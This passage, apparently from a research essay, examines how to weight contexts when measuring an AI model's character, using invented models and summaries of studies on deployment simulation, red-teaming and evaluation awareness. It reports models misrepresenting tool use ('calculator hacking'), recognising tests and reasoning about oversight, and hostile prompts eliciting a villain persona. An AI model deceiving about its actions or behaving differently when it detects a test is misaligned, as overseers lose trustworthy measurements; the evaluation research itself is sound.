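In real conversations the task, the topic and the kind of user all vary together, so it is hard to tell which of them made the difference. Trhlik and colleagues kept the choices fixed and changed only the task. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked outcomes while writing a school essay, it put preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog script, and for none when writing a news article or a Reddit post or answering a bare question. A homework service and a newspaper could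 therefore observe different priorities in the same model.

### Forecasting behavior from real traffic

If the main reason for deployment weighting is that it predicts behavior, its predictions can be tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sampled uniformly at random from the eligible user turns in real conversations with an older model. They kept each conversation up to and including the sampled turn (the prefix) and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were signs of misalignment, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

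The study measures misbehavior rather than personas, but the arithmetic is the same. The share of bad replies in the sample estimates the sum of m(x) · p(k | x), where *k* is now a kind of misbehavior. Common contexts come up often in the sample, so nobody has to list the kinds of context or weight them.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They made the forecasts for three of the releases retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the main forecasts after its release but before looking at the real rates.

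They compared the simulation with a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that OpenAI had selected because they made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in 6.7% of its replies to the challenging prompts and in about 0.11% of its replies in real use. The challenging prompts were also worse at predicting whether a real rate would rise or fall from one model to the next. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts 7 times (54%). The difference is large, but 13 cases is a small sample.

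The forecasts of the rates themselves were mixed. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehavior, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. So if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be around 7 or 15 in 100,000.

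But a high correlation is easier to get when some misbehaviors are hundreds of times more common than others. A harder test is to compare the forecast with the assumption that rates won't change. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their method would beat that assumption for GPT-5.4, and the data didn't support it (p = 0.66). The simulation gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. Many rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2, which made the old rate hard to beat in those categories. Rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in 8 of those.

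The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a more accurate prediction.

### Wrong weights or wrong rows?

A forecast like this can fail in two ways, which are easy to see in the formula:

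forecast = Σₓ m_old(x) · p_sim(k | x)

actual rate = Σₓ m_new(x) · p(k | x)

The weights may be wrong because the old traffic differs from the new, or the rows may be wrong because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. To isolate the error from the weights, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the same simulated environment on two sets of prefixes, one from conversations with GPT-5.2 and one from conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. They found that if the environment had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Most of the very large errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the environment.

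For this product, replacing one model's traffic with its successor's made a modest difference. A factor of 2.5 is small compared with the tenfold gap between model A's two products. But both sets of prefixes came from ChatGPT within about three and a half months, so we can't infer from them what would happen if GPT-5.4 moved to a companion app.

The method is less accurate with an older and more unusual mix of prompts. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, from people who received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. When 100,000 of these conversations supplied the prefixes, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Estimates based on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is useful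 to outside researchers, who can't see OpenAI's logs, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

### Whose use, and in which period?

Williams and colleagues had to define "actual use" for the OpenAI study. They excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, OpenAI's own employees, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They made these sensible exclusions partly for privacy and technical reasons, but as a result the forecasts describe only part of actual use, and a law firm on a business account may see something different.

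Nobody has a full record of the prompts people send to open-weight models, because people can run these models on their own computers. Aubakirova and colleagues note that a service like OpenRouter can't record this use.

What people use chatbots for also varies by country. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study with the same main title as the one by Chatterji and colleagues, covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use ranged from 55.0% of conversations in Nigeria to 63.7% in Brazil. The personal topics varied too, and included religious questions and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil. Work accounted for 18.5% of the Indian conversations, compared with 27% in the worldwide figures, although the Indian sample was young and included many students. If self-reflection brings out Flatterer, as personal conversations do in model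 A, the same model would be more of a flatterer in Brazil.

The choice of period can matter even more. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. On OpenRouter, programming's share of tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than 50% late that year. An average over the whole year would describe a mix of uses that may have existed only briefly, around the middle.

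Shorter periods also cause problems, because behavior can shift from week to week even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of misbehavior, rates varied more from week to week while one model was in use than they changed when the next model replaced it. For the categories that varied most, the change of model had the larger effect. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so the shifts don't all come from users, but a new system prompt changes the deployment weighting just as new users would.

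No time window is perfect for measuring how often people send each prompt, because a long one covers seasonal swings but a recent one is closer to the prompts the next model will receive. Williams and colleagues used long windows and concluded afterwards that recent traffic might have been better.

### Counting users, conversations or turns

Suppose a product has 100 users. Ninety-nine of them send one turn each, and the last sends 99. That person is 1% of the users and sends half of all the turns. In symbols, if user *u* sends nᵤ turns in total and nᵤ(x) of them in context *x*, and there are U users, the two weightings are:

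m_users(x) = (1/U) · Σᵤ nᵤ(x) / nᵤ

m_turns(x) = Σᵤ nᵤ(x) / Σᵤ nᵤ

One way to weight contexts is to work out each person's mix of contexts and then average over people. Another is to pool all the turns, so people count in proportion to how much they write.

Now suppose the 99 light users send model A ordinary requests, while the heavy user only role-plays, in 11 conversations of nine turns each. The heavy user then has 10% of the 110 conversations.

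| What gets equal weight | Heavy user's weight | Rogue's share |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1% | 0.004 |
| Conversations | 10% | 0.04 |
| Turns | 50% | 0.20 |

Rogue's share differs by a factor of 50 between the first and last rows, although all three rows cover the same people using the same model on the same day.

Researchers count different units. Williams and colleagues sampled turns, and Huang and colleagues sampled conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) averages each user's mix of topics across users. Aubakirova and colleagues counted tokens, which gives more weight to long documents and code. They report that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. At three times the length, programming would make up half of the tokens with only a quarter of the requests.

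The unit counted also matters when a persona changes during a conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters to seven models and kept the dialogues going for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually returned to their default manner, and did so faster when users gave them practical tasks. The personas will therefore seem very persistent to an evaluator who looks only at the first reply in each conversation, while counting every turn will move the average towards the default. The effect on real averages is probably smaller than the experiment suggests, because these dialogues were longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat.

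"The behavior that people will meet" could mean behavior per user or per turn, and the right unit depends on what one wants to predict. Someone predicting a typical customer's experience should count users, while a developer predicting how many harmful replies the model will produce next month should count turns.

### When users react to the model

The deployment weights used to help measure a model's character are partly an effect of that character, because people change what they ask once they see what a model does well. A model that writes good code attracts programmers, and one that handles grief with tact may get more messages from grieving people. The discussion so far has treated the weights, which come from users, as independent of the conditional profile, which comes from the model.

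Suppose, in the same example, that people enjoy flattery and come back for more personal conversations, so that each month personal conversations make up twice Flatterer's share from the month before. Role-play and hostile prompts stay at 0.025 and 0.005, and ordinary requests make up the rest. The general assistant starts with 7% personal conversations and a Flatterer share of 0.051. The next month, personal conversations rise to 10.2% and Flatterer to about 0.060. Personal conversations eventually settle at about 14% and Flatterer at about 0.070. A forecast of Flatterer's eventual share from the first month's traffic would be more than a quarter too low, even if we knew exactly how model A responds to every prompt.

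It is less clear how strong such effects are. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use of ChatGPT up to mid-2025 came from existing users, whose requests became more personal the longer they stayed. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) also finds a gradual increase in companion-like use, most of it role-play (43.3%) and conversations about mental health (24.3%). Both trends fit the idea that the model's replies draw people into new kinds of conversation, but new features or changing habits could also explain them.

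*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment with 200 participants, reports that talking with language models temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards a more personal focus. Different priorities may not lead people to send different prompts, and the shift may fade before their next conversation.

Replaying old conversations can't fully capture feedback, because the users in them were responding to the old model. The new model also takes over in the middle of a conversation whose earlier replies it didn't write. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. Their comparison of prefixes from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 is the best evidence on how large the feedback effect is. Any early reaction by users to the new model would show up as a difference between the two sets, and that difference was modest. The researchers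 caution that this is weak evidence about models with substantially new abilities, which are the most likely to change what people ask for.

### When models recognize a test

Even with perfect weights, an evaluator needs the right rows, and models may behave differently when they detect a test. Suppose an evaluator writes artificial role-play requests, and model A detects the test and plays Rogue 10% of the time instead of 40%. With the general assistant's weights, the evaluator would estimate Rogue's share at 0.005 instead of the true 0.0125.

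Ordinary tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of standard tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about oversight in 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Using prefixes from real conversations therefore helps estimate the distribution over personas in each context, as well as the weight each context should get.

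Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as tool output that looks fake, from suspicion caused by the task itself. They built a realistic imitation of the coding agent Claude Code and gave models everyday tasks modelled on their own institute's use of it. When asked which of two transcripts, one real and one simulated, was the test, the best model was right 62% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models still judged the simulated transcripts more test-like than real ones.

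If a task makes a model suspect it is being tested, this need not spoil the result. Souly and colleagues point out that if a test has the same distribution of tasks as real use, the same tasks will arouse suspicion in both. One participant in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the example of models mentioning the possibility of a test when tools throw errors, which seems to happen in both real and simulated deployment. This is another reason to take test prompts from actual use, though that isn't possible for high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models.

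### Does character depend on customers?

The most basic objection to deployment weighting is that it makes a model's character depend on who its customers are. We wouldn't normally say that a nurse became kinder by moving to a ward with politer patients. Suppose the companion app bans role-play and those users leave. The other three kinds of context now make up all of the app's use, and Rogue's share falls from 0.121 to 0.005 / 0.71, or about 0.007. The app may well be safer, but model A's parameters are unchanged, and it would play a villain as readily as before if someone asked.

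A model that has finished training but has no users yet has no deployment weighting of its own, so evaluators have to use one from an earlier model. Behavior that is rare in current use hardly affects the average, however severe it is. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

A defender could reply that some dispositions depend partly on a thing's surroundings, as some philosophers hold, and that character may be one of them. Or the defender could give up the claim that these figures describe the model alone. Vishwarupe and colleagues take a similar position on alignment, where they want researchers to tie their claims to the level at which they collected the evidence. Rogue's 0.0125 would then describe model A as a general assistant with particular users in a particular period, and 0.121 would describe model A in the companion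 app. Each figure predicts what users in its own setting will encounter. A third company considering building a tutor on model A could rely on neither figure and would have to estimate what its own students will ask.

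## What character results if the worst prompts count most?

Deployment weighting gives rare contexts very little weight. Hostile prompts make up 0.5% of the general assistant's use, so model A's behavior under them adds only 0.0025 to Rogue's share. An adversarial weighting gives more weight to contexts that bring out the trait in question more strongly, and in its pure form it counts only the worst context.

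### Why count rare prompts more?

Rare behavior adds up when a model has many users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the model will produce one harmful reply a day on average.

Some replies also do far more harm than others. Suppose the general assistant handles a million turns a day. Model A then gives 12,500 Rogue replies, 10,000 in role-play that users asked for and 2,500 in response to hostile prompts. If a Rogue reply in role-play does one unit of harm and a Rogue reply to a hostile prompt does 1,000, the replies to hostile prompts make up 20% of the Rogue replies but cause 99.6% of the harm.

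It doesn't follow that hostile prompts should get more weight in a description of character. An evaluator could keep the deployment weights and enter severity separately:

expected harm = Σₓ d(x) · r(x) · h(x)

Here d(x) is the context's share of actual use, r(x) is the probability of Rogue in that context, and h(x) is the harm a Rogue reply does there. This works if the evaluator knows the shares and they stay roughly the same.

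But some people search for a model's weak points, and their prompts are not a random sample of last month's traffic. Someone who finds a context that works can reuse it and tell others, so a prompt that nobody used one month may be common the next. For a person who wants Rogue and knows how to write hostile prompts, the useful forecast for model A is 0.50, not the average of 0.0125.

### The single worst context

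In symbols, the pure worst case is the largest share that any weighting can give Rogue:

max over m of Σₓ m(x) · r(x) = maxₓ r(x)

The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is there. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) met the same result in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, when they wanted to train a model that would do well on any mixture of texts. They note that with no limit on the mixture, the worst case "would consist of exactly one data point".

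Model A's worst context is a hostile prompt, where its persona distribution is 0.40 Helper, 0.10 Flatterer and 0.50 Rogue. These figures are the same for the general assistant and the companion app because they don't depend on how often users send hostile prompts. Counting only the worst context therefore avoids the objection that a model's character shouldn't change with its customers.

A worst-case score is limited because it describes only one context. A model that plays Rogue half the time under a single strange prompt gets the same 0.50 as a model that plays Rogue half the time under every prompt.

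Each trait also has its own worst context. Flatterer's share is highest in a personal conversation, at 0.30. No row of model A's table has both Rogue at 0.50 and Flatterer at 0.30, so the two figures don't belong to one persona distribution. An evaluator who takes the worst case of every vice gets a list of maxima, which need not add up to 1.

The maximum is also hard to estimate. Angell and colleagues report that rewording a query, with no attempt at manipulation, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A search that misses some wordings therefore gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. But because measurements are noisy, an evaluator who picks the worst-looking context and reports its rate from the same data will tend to overstate that rate, an error known as circular analysis.

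Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study a more modest quantity, the highest probability of a bad reply among *n* queries drawn from a fixed source. It tends to rise with *n* because a larger sample is more likely to include rare, worse queries. Using at most 1,000 queries, they forecast this maximum for samples of 10,000 to 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. A popular product is therefore likely to encounter worse cases than a small one with the same mix of users, so this version of the worst case again depends on the customers, in this case on how many there are.

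### Limiting how far the weights can move

Between the average and the maximum there is a range of weightings. One way to move along it is to let the evaluator choose the weights that are worst for the model, but to allow no context more than *c* times its share of use:

m(x) ≤ c · d(x) for every context x

With *c* = 1, every context keeps its actual share. As *c* grows, the evaluator can move more weight to the contexts that bring out Rogue. To maximize Rogue's share, the evaluator fills the worst context up to its limit, then the next worst, until the weights add up to 1. In the general assistant, with *c* = 10, hostile prompts get 0.05 and role-play gets 0.25. The remaining 0.70 has to go to contexts where Rogue never appears, so Rogue's share is 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.125.

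| c | Hostile prompts | Role-play | Everything else | Rogue's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.97 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.125 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Rogue's share rises in proportion to *c* until *c* is about 33, when hostile prompts and role-play hold all the weight. It then rises more slowly, as weight moves from role-play to hostile prompts, and reaches its maximum when *c* is 200.

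These figures are also averages over the worst part of actual use. With *c* = 10, the average covers the worst tenth, which contains all the hostile prompts (0.5% of use), all the role-play (2.5%) and another 7% where Rogue never appears. Specialists in financial risk call such an average the conditional value at risk, which for a bank might be the average loss on the worst 5% of days. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives the formula for a finite list of cases. Li, Namkoong and Xia use the same equivalence in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) to measure how badly a machine-learning model does on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, which corresponds to *c* = 1/α.

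The equivalence simplifies the calculation. Instead of searching through all the permitted weightings, one can look for the threshold η that makes this expression as small as possible:

η + c · Σₓ d(x) · max(r(x) − η, 0)

With *c* = 40, the best threshold is 0.40, the rate in role-play. Only the rate on hostile prompts is higher, by 0.10, so the result is 0.40 + 40 × 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.42, as in the table.

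Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest choosing *c* based on a group that matters. In an example about doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they set α at 5% because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up that share of the data. For model A, *c* could be chosen to cover other products. Role-play is 11.6 times as common in the companion app as in the general assistant, and no other kind of context increases by a larger factor. With *c* = 11.6, the general assistant's capped figure for Rogue is 0.145, and the companion app's actual share, 0.121, is below it. A company that wants to build a tutor on model A could use the same bound without knowing exactly what its students will ask, provided it is confident that no kind of context will be more than 11.6 times as common as in the general assistant.

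Alternatively, one can fix the highest acceptable share and work out how large a subpopulation must be to guarantee that its average stays within that limit. Li, Namkoong and Xia call the smallest such fraction of the population a certificate of robustness. If a Rogue share of up to 0.05 is acceptable, the general assistant meets this limit at *c* = 4, so any group of contexts that makes up at least a quarter of its use has an acceptable average. The companion app has no certificate because its ordinary average is already too high.

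### What should the limit apply to?

The limit can apply to individual prompts or to whole kinds of prompt. Suppose that 0.1% of the general assistant's use consists of garbled messages, that Rogue appears in 90% of the replies to them, and that the table includes them among ordinary requests. They would raise that row's average by only 0.001. With *c* = 200 and a limit on each kind, all the weight still goes to the hostile row, and Rogue's share is 0.50. With a limit on each prompt, 0.2 of the weight goes to the garbled messages, and Rogue's share is 0.58. Dividing the prompts more finely either leaves the worst case unchanged or makes it worse.

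Oren and colleagues had this problem with sentences. Their training text mixed news and restaurant reviews, and a limit on individual sentences tended to focus training on the oddest ones, including ungrammatical ones. They therefore applied the limit to topics, which they found by automatic clustering. When the mixture was 10% reviews, this reduced the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. They sensibly argue that the groups should be meaningful, but someone then has to draw up a list of kinds, as with equal weights. The choice of list does less damage here than it does with equal weights, because splitting a kind into parts that behave alike doesn't change the result.

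A limit can also permit mixtures that no product would have. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) argues that even moderate limits can be too pessimistic. In its medical example, doctors in the worst permitted case tested every healthy patient and no sick ones. Model A's table has the same flaw at *c* = 40, where the general assistant receives no ordinary requests. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* includes a formula that blends the ordinary average with the tail average, so every context keeps some of its usual weight. An even blend at *c* = 40 gives Rogue a share of 0.5 × 0.0125 + 0.5 × 0.42, or about 0.22, and ordinary requests keep at least half their usual weight.

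### Exponential tilting

The same dial can turn smoothly, with no limit at which a context suddenly stops gaining weight. Exponential tilting multiplies each context's share of use by a factor that grows with Rogue's probability there, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

m(x) = d(x) · e^(t·r(x)) / Σᵧ d(y) · e^(t·r(y))

When *t* = 0, every factor is 1 and the result is the deployment weighting. As *t* grows, the weight concentrates on the worst context. In the general assistant, Rogue's share is 0.086 at *t* = 5, 0.30 at *t* = 10, 0.46 at *t* = 20 and 0.497 at *t* = 50. Negative values of *t* move weight towards the contexts where the model behaves best.

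Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, use tilting to give unusual examples more or less weight in training, and show how tilting relates to the worst case. The tilted weights maximize Rogue's share minus a penalty for departing from actual use. The penalty is 1/*t* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₓ m(x) · log(m(x)/d(x)), which is zero when the two weightings agree and grows as they diverge. A larger *t* reduces the penalty for a given departure.

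Tilting and capping can give a persona the same share while weighting contexts differently. A tilt of about 6.15 gives Rogue a share of 0.125, as does a cap of 10. The cap multiplies the weight of both hostile prompts and role-play by ten, while the tilt multiplies hostile prompts by about 16 and role-play by about 8.5. Tilting responds to how bad each context is, while capping responds mostly to how the contexts rank. The cap is easier to explain to decision-makers, because "the worst tenth of use" is easier to understand than *t* = 6.15.

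### Does the worst case find every vice in every model?

The pure worst case faces a more basic objection, which comes from the Bayesian account of personas. On that account, a context is evidence about which persona is present. If we compare one persona with all the others together, the rule for updating is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the context is if a persona is present than if it isn't. Suppose a persona has prior odds of one to a million, and the context contains ten independent items, each four times as probable if the persona is present. The likelihood ratio is 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, so the posterior odds are about 1.05 to 1. Ten more such items would raise the odds to more than a million to one.

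The calculation is the same for any persona. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove a general version in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. If a badly behaved component of a model has any prior probability and is distinguishable enough from the rest, some context brings it out, and the context length needed to guarantee this grows only with the logarithm of the component's rarity. Reducing a persona's prior odds from one in a million to one in a billion raises the number of four-to-one items needed from ten to fifteen.

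If every persona with some prior probability can be reached in this way, the worst case ascribes every vice to every model, just as the best case would ascribe every virtue. Model A's 0.50 looks more informative only because its table has four rows and rests on the assumption that all hostile prompts behave alike. On the Bayesian account, a context with more evidence for Rogue would push the figure towards 1.

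We learn nothing about a particular model from a measurement that comes out the same for every model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this precise for red teams, the people or programs that look for ways to make a model misbehave. Suppose a red team's procedure would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If it would succeed against 90% of both, failure leaves the odds unchanged. The procedure is therefore informative only to the extent that the two success rates differ, however high they are.

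The objection does rest on an idealization. Real contexts have a maximum length, and the items in them are rarely independent. Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence accumulates more slowly than simple addition would imply. They write the log odds of a persona after *N* items as:

log odds = b + γ · Nˢ

Here b is the log of the prior odds, which is negative for an unlikely persona, γ is the strength of the evidence, and s (1 − α in the original notation) allows for diminishing returns when it is below 1. The persona reaches even odds at N\* = (−b/γ)^(1/s). In the example above, s = 1 gives ten items, but s = 0.5 would give about a hundred. Predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits the same kind of curve to a harmless task, learning the structure of a graph from context, and proposes that more complex hypotheses start with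 lower odds and so need more evidence. Diminishing returns delay the crossover but don't prevent it, so the objection still applies whenever the context can hold enough items.

### Counting the evidence

One reply is to ask how much evidence it takes for a persona to appear, rather than whether it can appear at all. Two models may both eventually reach even odds for Rogue, but if one gets there after ten items and the other after a hundred, the difference seems relevant to character. We make similar judgments about people. Someone who would take a small bribe differs from someone who would take only an enormous one, even though both can be bribed.

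The unit of evidence matters. One could measure evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. Ten items that each favor a hypothesis four to one carry 20 bits in total, about enough to overcome prior odds of one in a million. The evidence needed is then the prior odds expressed in bits, and those odds depend partly on which prompts the model itself would write. Model A and its twin could therefore get different scores even though they reply identically.

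Counting items from a shared set avoids this problem, because N\* depends only on how the model replies. But the result also depends on who chose the items and how strongly each one bears on the persona in that model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that training that makes bad behavior rarer might also make it more distinguishable, so that less text is needed to bring it out. A count of items is still the most promising of these measures for comparing models, as long as everyone uses the same items. However, it is a threshold and doesn't measure the persona's share of the model's character.

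### Robustness or character?

Capping how far the weights can depart from actual use also avoids the conclusion that every model has every vice. If a context turns up once in a billion turns, a cap of 10 limits its weight to one in 100 million, so a persona that appears only there gets almost no share. But the cap also makes the model's character depend on its customers again. With *c* = 10, Rogue's share is 0.125 in the general assistant and 0.41 in the companion app. The cap also doesn't restrict a real attacker, who can send the rare prompt as often as they like.

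It may be better to treat the pure worst case as a measure of robustness. The load at which a bridge collapses is important to know, but we can't learn from it how the bridge behaves on a normal day. Similarly, a developer can learn from Rogue's 0.50 what a determined person could get from model A. Philosophers who study dispositions face a related puzzle about "Achilles' heels", isolated weak spots in otherwise sturdy things.

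This reply fits the pure maximum well. It is less convincing as a reason to exclude all resistance to pressure from the definition of character, since how easily someone gives in is part of what we want to know about them. Unlike the maximum alone, the evidence count captures some of that resistance.

The result isn't a fact about the model alone either, even if we call it robustness. Kaur points out that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling method. Changing any of the last four can change the rate while the model stays the same.

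### Test prompts and ordinary traffic

Adversarial tests usually use a fixed set of prompts that their designers expect to cause trouble. OpenAI's set of challenging prompts poorly predicted how often models misbehaved in real use, and Kaur's results suggest why such sets can be unrepresentative. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public record of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against one another, but only about 0.056 against the real queries.

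The test prompts are of a narrow kind that ordinary users rarely send, so the test puts nearly all its weight on contexts that make up a tiny share of deployment. Kaur notes that a clean result therefore places no upper bound on the rate of harm in deployment, unless one adds an assumption that links the test prompts to those in deployment.

Even within the tested region, a clean result may establish little about rare behavior. If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 independent prompts, we can be 95% confident that its rate on prompts of that sort is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That would reassure a developer worried about a rate of 1%, but not one worried about a rate of one in 10,000.

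Kaur also lets the amount of evidence required depend on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator wants to distinguish a given rate of harm from half that rate, considers the two equally likely at first, and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator then needs 915 prompts with no harmful response if the given rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. Severity can therefore affect a decision by changing how much evidence is required, without changing how prompts are weighted.

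None of this shows that the test prompts are unlike real attacks. The public record that Kaur used contains mostly ordinary conversations, and hostile prompts could differ greatly from those and still resemble what attackers send. Checking this would require a large collection of real adversarial traffic, and Kaur knows of none that is public.

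## When does the choice of weighting reverse a comparison between models?

People often measure a model's character to compare it with another model's. A company choosing between two models may not care whether Helper's share is 0.94 or 0.64, as long as the same model comes out ahead under both weightings. But sometimes the choice of weighting changes which model comes out ahead.

### A steadier rival

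Suppose the company is comparing model A with another invented model, model B, which has this conditional profile:

| Kind of context | Helper | Flatterer | Rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Personal conversations | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Requested role-play | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Hostile prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Model B flatters more than model A on ordinary requests, but its behavior changes much less from one kind of context to another. Helper's share in the two models depends on the weighting as follows:

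| Weighting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 0.9365 | 0.8935 |
| Companion app | 0.693 | 0.845 |
| Four kinds equally | 0.6425 | 0.8375 |
| Worst context only | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The Helper persona is more probable in model A than in model B under the general assistant weighting, but less probable under the other three. The order also reverses for the Flatterer persona, which is less probable in model A under the general assistant weighting (0.051 against 0.105) but more probable under the companion app weighting (0.186 against 0.14).

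To find where the order flips, subtract model B's Helper column from model A's and average the differences. Model A's lead is then:

lead = 0.07 · m(ordinary) − 0.15 · m(personal) − 0.30 · m(role-play) − 0.40 · m(hostile)

If a product gets only ordinary requests and personal conversations, and *s* is the share of ordinary requests, then model A's lead in Helper is 0.07s − 0.15(1 − s). The lead is zero when s = 0.15 / 0.22, or about 68%. Model A has more Helper above that share, and model B has more below it.

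Of the other three kinds of context, personal conversations are the least damaging to model A. If they make up the rest of the use, model A is ahead if more than 68% of requests are ordinary. If the rest is all hostile prompts, that threshold rises to 0.40 / 0.47, or about 85%. So model A is ahead above 85% and model B is ahead below 68%, whatever the mix of other requests. Between 68% and 85%, the order depends on that mix.

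### When every weighting gives the same order

No weighting can give model B a larger share of Rogue than model A. Model A's shares are 0, 0, 0.40 and 0.50, and model B's are 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.05, so model A's share is at least as large in every row.

Let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities of a trait in context *x* for two models. The first model's average is at least as high as the second's under every weighting exactly when a(x) ≥ b(x) in every context. This condition is usually called dominance.

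The proof uses the difference between the averages, which is Σₓ m(x) · (a(x) − b(x)). If a(x) ≥ b(x) everywhere, no term is negative, so neither is the sum. If b(x) > a(x) in even one context, putting all the weight on that context gives the second model the higher average.

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) prove the same result in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* for indices such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which averages scores for health, education and standard of living. They point out that dominance doesn't require scores to share a scale. Suppose a judge marks flattery more severely in personal conversations than in coding. An average of the two scores may then mean little, but a model that scores higher than another on both will still do so however either score is rescaled, as long as the rescaling preserves order.

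Dominance fails if there is even one exception. It holds for Rogue in a table with only four rows, but if every prompt had its own row, model B would probably play Rogue more often than model A on some unusual prompt.

### How far can an average move?

Model B's Helper share changes less than model A's from one weighting to another, because it varies less between contexts. The total variation distance between two weightings makes this precise:

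TV(m, m′) = ½ · Σₓ |m(x) − m′(x)|

The distance between two weightings is the amount of weight that has to move between contexts to turn one into the other. Going from the general assistant's weights to equal weights moves 0.65 from ordinary requests, which fall from 0.90 to 0.25, to the other three kinds, so the distance is 0.65.

Moving a unit of weight from one context to another changes the average by the difference between the trait's probabilities in those two contexts. That difference can't exceed the trait's range, its highest probability minus its lowest. Therefore:

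|average under m − average under m′| ≤ TV(m, m′) × range

| Model | Range of Helper | Bound | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.294 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.056 |

The choice of weighting therefore has little effect when a trait varies little across contexts. Even someone who knew nothing about model B's users could say that Helper's share was between 0.80 and 0.90. This holds only if the range covers every context that might get weight, and a search can easily miss the extremes.

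Trhlik and colleagues had models compare 15 countries in each task, then measured the gap between the average ranks of richer "Global North" countries and the rest. For questions with factual answers, such as which country has a higher life expectancy, the gap changed by only 0.4 places between tasks. For matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", it changed by 1.9 places on average. The mix of tasks therefore matters less when evaluating answers to factual questions than when evaluating matters of taste.

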